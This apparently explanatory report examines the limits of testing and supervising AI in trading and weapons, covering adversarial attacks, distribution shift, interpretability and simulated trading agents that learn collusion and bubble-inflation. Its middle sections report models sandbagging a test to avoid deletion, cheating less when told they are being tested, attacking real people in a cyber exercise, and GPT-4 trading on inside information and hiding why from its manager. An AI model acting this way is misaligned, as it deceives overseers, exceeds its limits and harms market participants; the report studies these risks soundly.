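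The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and correct its mistakes. This helps, but the resulting models still make many mistakes under attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest image classifiers trained this way. The four classified between 71% and 80% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under a standard attack that could change each colour value by at most 1.6% of its range, the same limit used in their training, accuracy fell to between 42% and 62%.

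Reznik and colleagues then generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, with one labelling the picture "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. On pictures designed to make a given model disagree with another, the model matched individual people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched them about 86% of the time. The models' average had to be 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two models matched it. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, whereas one person agreed with another 81% of the time.

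More data and computing power have not removed deep learning models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that robustness improved only logarithmically, so each further gain takes several times as much data. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that letting a model reason for longer can help against image attacks, but only if the model is already fairly robust. If the model badly misreads the image, the extra reasoning starts from a false description.

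### Conditions the training data did not contain

A model can also fail without an opponent, because it learns whatever patterns its training data contain, including temporary ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

For most of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to rise when shares fell, so a portfolio of both was steadier than shares alone. In 2022 inflation and rising interest rates drove both down together. Suppose a model trained on the earlier years puts 60% of a fund in shares and 40% in bonds, and that yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16% for shares and 8% for bonds. If the correlation between them is ρ, the fund's standard deviation in percent is

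$$\sqrt{9.6^2 + 3.2^2 + 2\rho \times 9.6 \times 3.2}$$

This comes to 8.8% at ρ = −0.4 and 11.8% at ρ = 0.6. The fund has become a third riskier, although neither shares nor bonds have become more volatile. An alarm that checked each market separately for unusual movements would not go off, because only the correlation between them has changed.

Battlefield conditions change, partly because the enemy changes them deliberately. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that a war drifts further from a model's training data the longer it lasts, and that new uniforms can upset a system that classifies combatants. Their white paper argues from scenarios and reports no trials. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise an army's soldiers largely by their camouflage pattern and the army issues a new one, the classifier would start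 to miss soldiers. It could also mistake farmers wearing surplus jackets in the old pattern for soldiers.

A classifier normally gives no warning when an input is unfamiliar. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities that must add up to 100% across their categories. If the categories are "tank", "truck" and "bus" and the picture shows a tractor, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become a 94% probability of a tank. The figure compares "tank" with the other two labels and does not measure whether any of them fits. Developers can add a separate detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, but they have to choose how to measure similarity, and a picture of something new can still look ordinary by that measure.

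### Learning after deployment

One way to handle changing conditions is to let the model keep learning. Most AI systems' weights stay fixed after training, but a continual learning system keeps updating them from new data while in use. The security researcher Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that this undermines the certification of weapons, which establishes that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions on a particular date. After enough updates, the weapon in use is no longer the system that was certified. An enemy who knows that the weapon learns can also use camouflage and decoys to make it learn false patterns. Areej gives no example of this happening, and stresses that the recent drone attacks in Ukraine involved autonomy but not weapons that adapted to the battlefield.

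Training a model on new data can also destroy an ability it already has. Suppose a trading model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it buys when the result is positive and sells when it is negative. In calm markets, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 1, which the model produces with both weights at 0.5. In a crisis, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is −1. If the model then trains only on crisis data, the first weight falls to −1, but the second stays at 0.5 because its input is zero and it doesn't affect the error. When calm returns, the output is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model sells when it should buy. Weights of −1 and 2 would produce the right output in both markets, but training only on crisis data cannot raise the second weight to 2.

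A neural network can lose what it has already learned when it is trained on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in a small network that learned to add one to single digits and then lost the skill while learning to add two. The usual remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which works as long as someone has kept the right old examples. A more cautious firm can freeze the model, retrain it at intervals and test each version before release, but the model in use is then always somewhat out of date.

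### What a clean test record proves

Since people cannot read a model's rule, they mostly judge it by testing. How much they can conclude depends on the number of trials. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

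After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At close to that rate, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still fail about ten times a day. There were 41,000 allied missions in the Patriot case. An army would need 123,000 trials without a failure to be equally confident that an air defence classifier would misidentify fewer than one flight in 41,000.

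Trials are often less independent than they look. Three thousand video frames from 30 flights may contain little more information than 30 trials, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 10%. The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose a model does 99% of its work in conditions like those of the 3,000 trials and 1% in conditions that nobody tested. The clean record places no limit on failures in that 1%, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. If testers find a failure and the developers retrain the model to fix it, the result is a different model, and the count of clean trials starts again. A firm that retrained its model every night would have to repeat all 3,000 trials every day.

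*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) similarly criticizes current practice, arguing that even a flawless evaluation before release captures only one moment in a system's life. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition encourages developers to release quickly, which leaves less time for whatever testing is possible.

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, not just a sample, but it requires an exact statement of what counts as an error. Engineers can write one for the rule "never hold more than $10 million of stock", while nobody has a formula for "never mistake a civilian for a soldier" that refers only to the pixels in an image.

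### Models that respond differently to tests

The assumption that use resembles the test has become less reliable for large language models, the networks behind chatbots and most AI agents. These models take in long descriptions of their situation, which often contain signs of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for behaviour its developers did not intend. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

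A model can detect that it may be in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the important question is how much its behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) recounts their finding that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed or by how much, which anyone would need to know to correct the test results.

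In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and used a single task for this comparison. If the figures held more widely, a tester whose trials were recognisable as tests would underestimate cheating by a factor of almost five.

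Models can also score below their ability on tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test given to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

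A deep learning model can overstep its bounds when it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's reasoning often treated the targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

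Asking a model what it did is an unreliable way to check its behavior. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, and when the testers asked, the models identified their own wrongdoing less than half the time.

All this evidence concerns language models. A network that labels single images or forecasts a price from a few hundred numbers receives far less information that could distinguish a test from real use. Software without deep learning can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that detected emissions tests and reduced diesel cars' pollution during them. Outside researchers later found that routine in the cars' software, but a language model contains no such routine to find.

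### Looking inside

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular output. Some estimate how much each input contributed, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected the label. Others fit a simple rule to the model's behaviour. These methods can expose gross errors, such as a classifier that identifies tanks by the mud around them. But they cannot show that the model follows the simple rule for every input, because the same explanation can fit several different models.

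Suppose two trading models each take two inputs, and buy when the output is positive and sell when it is negative. One multiplies the inputs, $f = x_1x_2$. The other adds them and subtracts one, $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. When both inputs are 1, both models output 1, and a small rise in either input raises the output of both models by the same amount. An explanation based on the effect of small changes would therefore be the same for both models, with each input contributing equally to the decision to buy. But when both inputs are −3, the first model outputs 9 and buys, while the second outputs −7 and sells. A risk manager who relied on the explanation to approve either model could not tell which one the firm had. More test points would distinguish these two, but with billions of weights, many different models can agree on every tested input and still differ on untested inputs.

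Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of working out the computation inside the network. In 2023 researchers had some success breaking a small network's activity into combinations of neurons that seemed to represent recognisable concepts. By 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, the method had disappointed. Different teams mapped the same model differently, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

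Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this pessimism in October 2026. In a preliminary audit of one mid-sized language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. For example, a neuron in an older image model had seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but according to Cammarata it detects V-shapes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* collects reactions ranging from comparisons with the field's greatest advances to "fine" from several specialists, and concludes that the work is important but does not mean interpretability will soon be solved. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the result but also judges the field "very far from being solved".

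Even if every neuron in a network were correctly labelled, predicting the network's behaviour in a new situation would require knowing how millions of those neurons would combine there. Knight Capital's engineers had more information than labels would give, since they could read every rule in their software, but they still did not foresee what would happen when old and new code ran together.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms in a network, but it now favours work likely to improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough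 to be the main line of defence. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes one such tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, partway through working out an answer.

The change is urgent because supervisors of AI agents rely heavily on an easier method, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, and that method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

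Banks and armies can sometimes use tools to detect that a model is doing something wrong, and investigators can often learn more after an incident than they could a few years ago. But no tool can yet certify in advance that a large model will stay within its intended bounds.

### People are opaque too

Banks supervise traders and armies supervise soldiers without being able to read their brains or predict their every decision. It is not obvious why they should need to understand a machine's internal workings to supervise it.

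Control does not require a complete understanding of the thing under control. Banks supervise traders by setting position limits, having other staff record and settle the trades, and looking into results that seem too good. When Nick Leeson brought down Barings Bank in 1995 with losses of more than £800 million, the problem was that he ran both the trading and the office that recorded it. Similar controls work on an opaque model, and in some ways a model is easier to supervise than a person, because engineers can run it a million times on invented cases, replay a bad decision exactly, and record everything that happens inside it.

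But supervisors of people also have many advantages they rarely notice. They share their subordinates' senses and upbringing, so they can guess which situations will cause confusion. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this helps. On pictures where the models' answers were no use for predicting a person's choice, other people's answers predicted it about six times out of seven. A new recruit who meets something strange will often stop and ask, whereas a classifier still returns an answer such as "tank, 94%". People also make mistakes more or less independently. If each of 100 traders has a 1% chance of badly misreading the market on a given day, they are very unlikely to all do so together, but if one of 100 copies of a model with the same inputs misreads it, they all will. The risk of losing a job or going to prison also deters some people from doing wrong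 before any supervisor has to act.

External limits can make up for much of this difficulty when a machine can measure what is being limited. A bank can block any trade that would take a model's holding of a stock above $10 million, without knowing why the model generated it. An army cannot enforce a rule to spare civilians this way, because the weapon would need a classifier to identify them.

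## Can trading agents learn strategies their firms never intended?

A bank can cap a trading program's holdings without knowing how the program makes money, but the program can stay within the cap and still profit in ways that harm the market. Firms want profit, while the public wants prices that reflect what assets are worth and enough buyers and sellers to keep trading through a shock. These aims often coincide, because a trader who buys an underpriced share makes money and also moves the price towards its value. They conflict when a trader can earn more by pushing a price away from its value, or by trading so little that the price stays wrong, and training that rewards only profit then favours the harmful strategy.

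Trading agents, programs that choose their own trades, can learn strategies that nobody at the firm thought of. This can happen when they are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. A programmer who writes a manipulative strategy knows about it, but if an agent learns one, the firm's managers may notice only that profits are good. *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017) describes an early attempt to study the problem by Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. Wellman worried that trading agents would learn to manipulate markets, and his team reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to work out how to detect it.

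### Val and Flo

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall imagined two deep learning models that choose and carry out their own trades. Hall, a former trader, spoke as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK's financial system.

The first model, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth from economic data and past prices, then buys if the asset is cheap and sells if it is expensive. Its managers add risk limits. They may also fine-tune it by having a person repeatedly choose between two possible responses. This brings its behaviour closer to what they want, but nobody has written down the reward it is trained on.

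At first Val makes the market more efficient. It outperforms human traders during a long calm period, so investors move their money to Val and similar models. As more money goes into the same mispriced assets, each trade earns less, and firms borrow more to keep their profits up. For example, ignoring borrowing costs, a fund whose assets earn 4% a year can return 12% to its investors by holding $3 of assets for every $1 they invest. If the assets earn only 1%, the fund needs $12 of assets for every $1 to return the same 12%. If the assets then fell by about 8%, the investors would lose everything, compared with 33% before.

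Hall had seen something similar as a young trader, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The fund, whose founders included Nobel laureates, used the latest quantitative methods, but its risk calculations left out earlier turbulent periods such as 1987. Val could fail in the same way if conditions changed suddenly. A tiny change in prices might also switch its output from "buy" to "strong sell", much as adversarial examples cause image classifiers to mislabel pictures. A manager could not easily tell whether the model had made a mistake or found something important.

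The second model, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If it predicts that a fund will sell more tomorrow, it sells today, even if the asset is already cheap. Hall worries that Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and then act to make a shock worse. Suppose a fund must sell its shares if the price falls to $90, and the price is now $91. Flo sells 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $90.50, which pushes the price to $90. The fund's forced selling drives the price down much further, and Flo buys the shares back at an average of $82, for a profit of $850,000. Its managers could mistake this for a well-timed trade. Human traders face the same temptation, which regulators address with rules against market abuse, but a human who did this on purpose would know what they were doing.

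Flo might show such behaviour only during a market shock. A firm that tested it in calm markets would then miss the behaviour, which would first appear when supervisors have the least time to work out what is happening.

Hall was describing possible future models and saw nothing like them in the market at the time. A survey by the Dutch regulator had found that trading firms mostly used simple statistical models rather than neural networks. Hall also understood that some firms used deep learning to find trading signals but acted on those signals through more predictable programs.

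In April 2025 the full committee similarly warned that models might learn that crises are profitable and take actions that make them more likely, according to The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025). The committee added that models could help firms collude or manipulate markets without a manager intending or knowing about it.

### How an agent learns from its profits

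Neither warning rests on an observed case, so the best evidence comes from simulated markets, where researchers can see every agent's orders. Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from taking that action in that situation, including profit in later rounds. After each action, the agent updates one entry:

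$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho\, Q_{\text{best}})$$

Here π is the profit the agent just made, and $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the highest entry for the situation it has reached. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new experience gets. The discount factor ρ is the value of a dollar earned next round relative to a dollar earned now.

Suppose the old entry is 100, the agent earns 8, and the best entry for the new situation is 110. With ρ = 0.95, the new experience is worth 8 + 0.95 × 110 = 112.5. With α = 0.1, the entry rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 112.5 = 101.25. Because the formula includes the value of the next situation, an agent can learn to accept a smaller profit now to reach a better situation, without any model of why it is better.

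In most rounds the agent takes the action with the highest entry, and in the rest it picks at random to test whether other actions have become more profitable. The share of random choices starts high and shrinks towards zero.

### Collusion without communication

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning agents into a simulated market. In each round, the agents trade a new asset whose value they know exactly. A noise trader buys or sells at random. Long-term investors, who ignore news about the asset, buy more when its price is low and less when it is high. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the agents and the noise trader, but cannot tell who placed which order.

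The main experiments used two agents, each with 15 possible order sizes. An agent saw the current asset's value and the previous round's value and price, which gave 3,100 possible situations and a table of 46,500 entries. The agents used no neural network, and anyone could have read the whole table.

To see why two such agents might gain by trading less, suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual and each unit they buy raises its price by $1. Ignoring the random orders, the outcomes are:

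| | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

The agents earn the most in total by buying three units each, as a cartel would. But either one can then earn more by increasing its purchases, so holding back is hard to sustain in a single round. It is easier when the same traders meet repeatedly.

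Consider a simpler game in which two traders each earn 10 a round by cooperating. A trader who defects earns 15 once, after which the other retaliates and both earn 5 in every later round. If δ is the discount factor, cooperating for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$10 \ge 15(1-\delta) + 5\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge 0.5$$

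With δ = 0.95, the value used in the main experiments, cooperating is worth 200 and defecting 110. With δ = 0.3, defecting is worth more (about 17, compared with about 14 for cooperating), so cooperation breaks down.

The threat of retaliation works only if each trader can tell when the other has defected. Traders in most markets cannot see who placed which order, but they can see the price. They can therefore hold back while the price moves moderately and trade aggressively after it moves too far. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

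The agents learned strategies of this kind when there was little random trading. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way from that level to the profits of a full cartel. In the first example, three-quarters of the way would be $17.50 each.

Dou and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the agents were using price triggers, since higher profits alone would not prove it. First, they forced one trained agent to place a larger order for a single round. That agent earned more than usual in that round, and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and by the round after that the retaliation had largely faded. Second, they added unexpected orders from the noise trader. An order equal to about 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5% to 15% all triggered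 a similar burst of aggressive trading.

The second test is more convincing. When the agents could no longer see the previous price, their extra profit disappeared. If the profit had come only from the agents being too cautious, it should have remained.

Dou (2025) explains how agents that know nothing about their rivals can arrive at such a strategy. Early on, when the agents all trade at random, large orders do well and get high entries in the table. As random choices become rarer, the agents all place large orders at once, which lowers their profits and the entries for large orders. The entries for small orders change little because the agents seldom place them. Eventually, small orders have the higher entries in situations where the last price move was moderate. Both agents then place small orders, so the price again moves moderately and the cycle repeats. After a large price move, however,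 large orders still have the highest entries, so the agents retaliate, although no entry in the table represents a rival or a punishment.

When random trading was heavy, the agents also earned more than competitive profits, but for a different reason. In a simplified example that ignores later rounds, a large order earns 16 on average and a small one 14. In one unlucky round, the noise trader buys heavily at the same time as the agent, and the agent loses 400. With a learning rate of 0.01, its estimate for the large order falls from 16 to 11.84. The agent then switches to small orders and places large ones only in rare random trials, so the low estimate is seldom corrected. An equally lucky round would raise the estimate to about 20, but the agent would keep placing large orders and the estimate would drift back towards 16. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and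 the agents end up too cautious. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, the other did not respond.

Dou and colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the excessive caution "artificial stupidity". The caution seems less likely to last in a real market. An over-cautious agent misses profits that its owner could collect without provoking retaliation, so competing firms have a reason to fix the fault. In a noisy market, though, they might need years of data to notice it. By contrast, a firm that made its agent more aggressive in a market with price triggers would set off retaliation and might conclude that the change was a mistake.

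Both patterns made it harder for others to trade without moving the price, and made prices less informative. In the two-agent example, when an asset is worth $12 more than usual, its price rises by $8 if the agents compete but by only $6 if they hold back, so the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds. In the simulated market with little noise, the long-term investors lost about 108 units a round to the two agents. They would have lost most of that even if the agents had competed, because the agents knew more than the investors did. If the agents' profits would have been about 10% lower under competition, collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 units.

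Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. He points out that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair criticism of the word, especially for the over-cautious agents, and Dou and colleagues accept that other economists might not count that case as collusion either. The lack of agreement does not change the harm to other traders, but it matters for the law, because US competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent and would find neither here.

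### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in these experiments could raise their profits by holding back, but they did not create price swings. In later work, the researchers studied agents that estimate how their current trades will change the market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market that also contains trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

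The planning agents learned to exploit trend followers. When an asset became more valuable, the agents bought aggressively together, pushing its price too high, then sold together as the price fell back. For example, suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. The agents buy at an average of $102, trend followers join in, and the price reaches $110. If the agents sell at an average of $108 before the price returns to $104, they make $6 a share, compared with $2 if they had held until the price settled at $104. A trend follower who bought at $108 loses $4 when the price returns to $104.

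Growing a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Near the top, each agent gains by selling before the others. If it expects them to do the same, it should sell earlier still, so the bubble may never grow. If one agent sells early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong.

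Economists already knew that speculators could profit in this way. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites a model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann in which rational speculators amplify the trades of trend followers, and derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker. Dou's simulations further show that agents can find and coordinate the strategy by themselves. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) considers the strategy potentially more damaging to market stability than the earlier form of collusion, because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative.

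This resembles Hall's "Flo", though the agents in Goldstein's illustration exaggerate a real change in value. At the extreme, Flo would try to cause the crisis itself.

### Language models that break rules

A Q-learning agent has no information about the law unless someone builds it into the reward or the list of actions. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about the law, but this does not guarantee that they will follow it. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the role of a stock trader at an invented company. They put it under pressure to improve its results, then gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and when it reported to its manager it hid the real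 reason for the trade.

The experiment tested a model that is now outdated, but later models still break rules in other settings, as the cheating described in the previous section shows. Those tests did not involve trading, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a current model would act on an inside tip. But one model cheated far less when its instructions identified the task as a benchmark, so a firm has reason to doubt the results of a compliance test that its model can recognise as a test.

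Hall anticipated this problem. Even if firms train agents on regulators' rule books (discussed in a later section), they would have to check that an agent follows the rules for their own sake and has not just learned to avoid getting caught. A firm can test this only if the agent cannot tell when somebody is checking.

### Would the same thing happen in a real market?

The agents in the collusion study learned very slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on their strategies. At one round a second during US trading hours, that would be between about three and a half years and 8,500 years. A thousand rounds a second would shorten it to between one day and eight and a half years. But the simulated agents learned each asset's true value at the end of every round, and real traders may wait months to find out what a share was worth.

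Dou and colleagues reply that firms do not need to train agents in live markets. Hedge funds already use simulated markets to train programs that carry out trades, and the researchers could complete an experiment of 1,000 separate runs in at most six hours on a cluster of 400 processor cores. This largely answers the objection about time. But an agent trained in simulation would enter the real market against rivals it had never met in training.

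The agents in the study were all of the same type and learned together. The results held across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and also when the market maker used Q-learning, but real markets are much more varied. An agent that a bank has trained against copies of itself may hold back when it meets a hedge fund's agent, which may take advantage of it. Adding agents also weakened collusion in the study, and real markets can have thousands of participants. But relatively few firms may have the same information about a particular asset at the same time, and Hall expects firms to adopt increasingly similar models as they discover which perform best.

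The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over better than experiments on people, because an AI agent does not know whether it is in a laboratory. This is true of a Q-learning agent with a table of prices and values, which cannot behave better because someone is watching, but less true of language models, which can often recognise a test. The argument also does not address differences between the markets themselves. If a price trigger depends on the steady, simple trading of the simulation's long-term investors, it could fail in a market where investors change their minds, even though the agent is following the same table.

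Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which agents learned on their own to collude or manipulate prices in live securities trading. The lack of confirmed cases is only limited evidence that this hasn't happened, because, as Goldstein points out, researchers cannot see which traders use which algorithms. Firms are developing the technology. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and The Guardian cites an International Monetary Fund report that more than half of patents from high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. Neither fact shows that a firm has given an agent as much freedom as Flo.

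Investigators would also need to know what to look for, since agents that learn by themselves leave no incriminating messages. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* argues that regulators need a statistic that reflects the order of price changes. Suppose a share repeatedly rises by $2 a day for three days and then falls by $2 a day for three days. Shuffling the days would not alter the size of the daily changes, so a measure of daily volatility could not detect the pattern, but comparing daily changes with two-day changes could. The variance of the daily changes is 4, so the variance of two-day changes would be 8 if successive days were unrelated. In this pattern it is about 10.7. Ordinary trend following can also raise that number, so a regulator who found a high value would still have to examine individual accounts to learn who was driving the price.

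## Do many AI traders acting at once make markets less stable?

The trading programs in a market can cause a crash if they all sell at the same moment for the same reason, even if each one trades sensibly, without deception and within its limits.

### When every fund cuts its risk at once

Many funds limit how much they expect to gain or lose on a typical day. Suppose a fund sets this limit at $1 million. If prices usually move by 1% a day, the fund can hold $100 million of shares, but if they start moving by 2% a day, it has to sell half. Selling is prudent for the fund, but it lowers prices and makes the market look more volatile, so other funds with similar limits have to sell too.

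The feedback formula from the first section shows why the number of similar funds matters. Suppose each fund responds to a 1% fall with sales that lower the price by a further 0.02%. A fund that tested its program alone would find that a 1% fall grows to 1.02%, which is too little to worry about. With ten such funds the same fall grows to 1.25%, and with 45 it grows to 10%. With 50, the selling never dies out. But if 30 other funds buy just as heavily when the price falls, the 1% fall with 45 sellers grows to only 1.43%. Traders who react differently from one another can therefore protect a market even if none is especially skilful.

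In August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical rules to pick shares lost heavily within days, although the market as a whole barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, causing losses at funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell as well. In their simulation, a simple strategy of this type lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another because they had learned from the same price history.

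### Copying others and reaching the same conclusion

Writers on AI often use "herding" both for traders who copy one another and for traders who reason from the same models and data. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the economists Hansen and Lee (2025) reserve the word for traders who ignore their own information and follow the crowd. The distinction matters because the two behaviours cause different problems.

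Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and its price stays at $50. Each trader receives a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get good tips and buy. The third gets a bad tip, but can infer the other two tips from the purchases. The odds that the asset is worth $100 are then

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{7}{3}$$

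This is a 70% chance, so the third trader should buy despite the bad tip. Every later trader is in the same position, so their purchases reveal nothing about their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade.

If a hundred traders each followed their own tip, the majority would almost always be right. If they copied one another as above, the crowd would end up wrong about 16% of the time. If they all followed the same tip from one model, they would all be wrong 30% of the time.

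Price changes can stop the copying. After two purchases, a market maker who understood the tips would raise the price to about $84. The third trader, who values the asset at $70, should then sell. Price changes do less to correct a mistake in a shared model. If the model's estimate for a share worth $60 is $100, its users will all keep buying at $70, $80 and $90.

### Language models in a herding experiment

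Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment by the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino on 32 finance professionals in London. The rules resembled the example above, with an asset worth 0 or 100 and private tips that were right 70% of the time. In each of eight periods, eight traders stated what they would do after a good tip and after a bad one. A computer then picked one of them to trade, and the price changed in response. Hansen and Lee replaced the people with four language models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, and averaged the results.

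In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so following one's own tip was always best. The models did this in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models never sold on good news and bought on bad, whereas people made that mistake 3.4% of the time. In about 9% of decisions, the models made the same trade whatever the tip was, but in those cases they went against the crowd.

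In the second version, the market maker thought there was probably no news about the asset and changed the price only slowly. Traders could then profit by copying others, because a run of purchases gave them more information than the price did. The models followed their own tips in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for people, and never joined the herd. Hansen and Lee call following one's own tip "rational", but in this version it sometimes cost the models money. Joining the herd would have been the better choice in more than a third of their decisions.

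The models' written reasoning suggests why they didn't copy earlier trades. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they valued the asset from their own tip alone and ignored what those trades implied. One model with a bad tip bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. Under the experiment's formula, a trader who took account of the price should have valued it at about 7. The models' independence was therefore partly a mistake, and a firm that wanted higher profits would have reason to correct it.

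Hansen and Lee tested a version of that correction by telling the models in their prompts when following the crowd was optimal. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. This shows that models can herd when told that it is profitable, but not that they would work this out themselves. A separate prompt to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits barely changed the models' behaviour.

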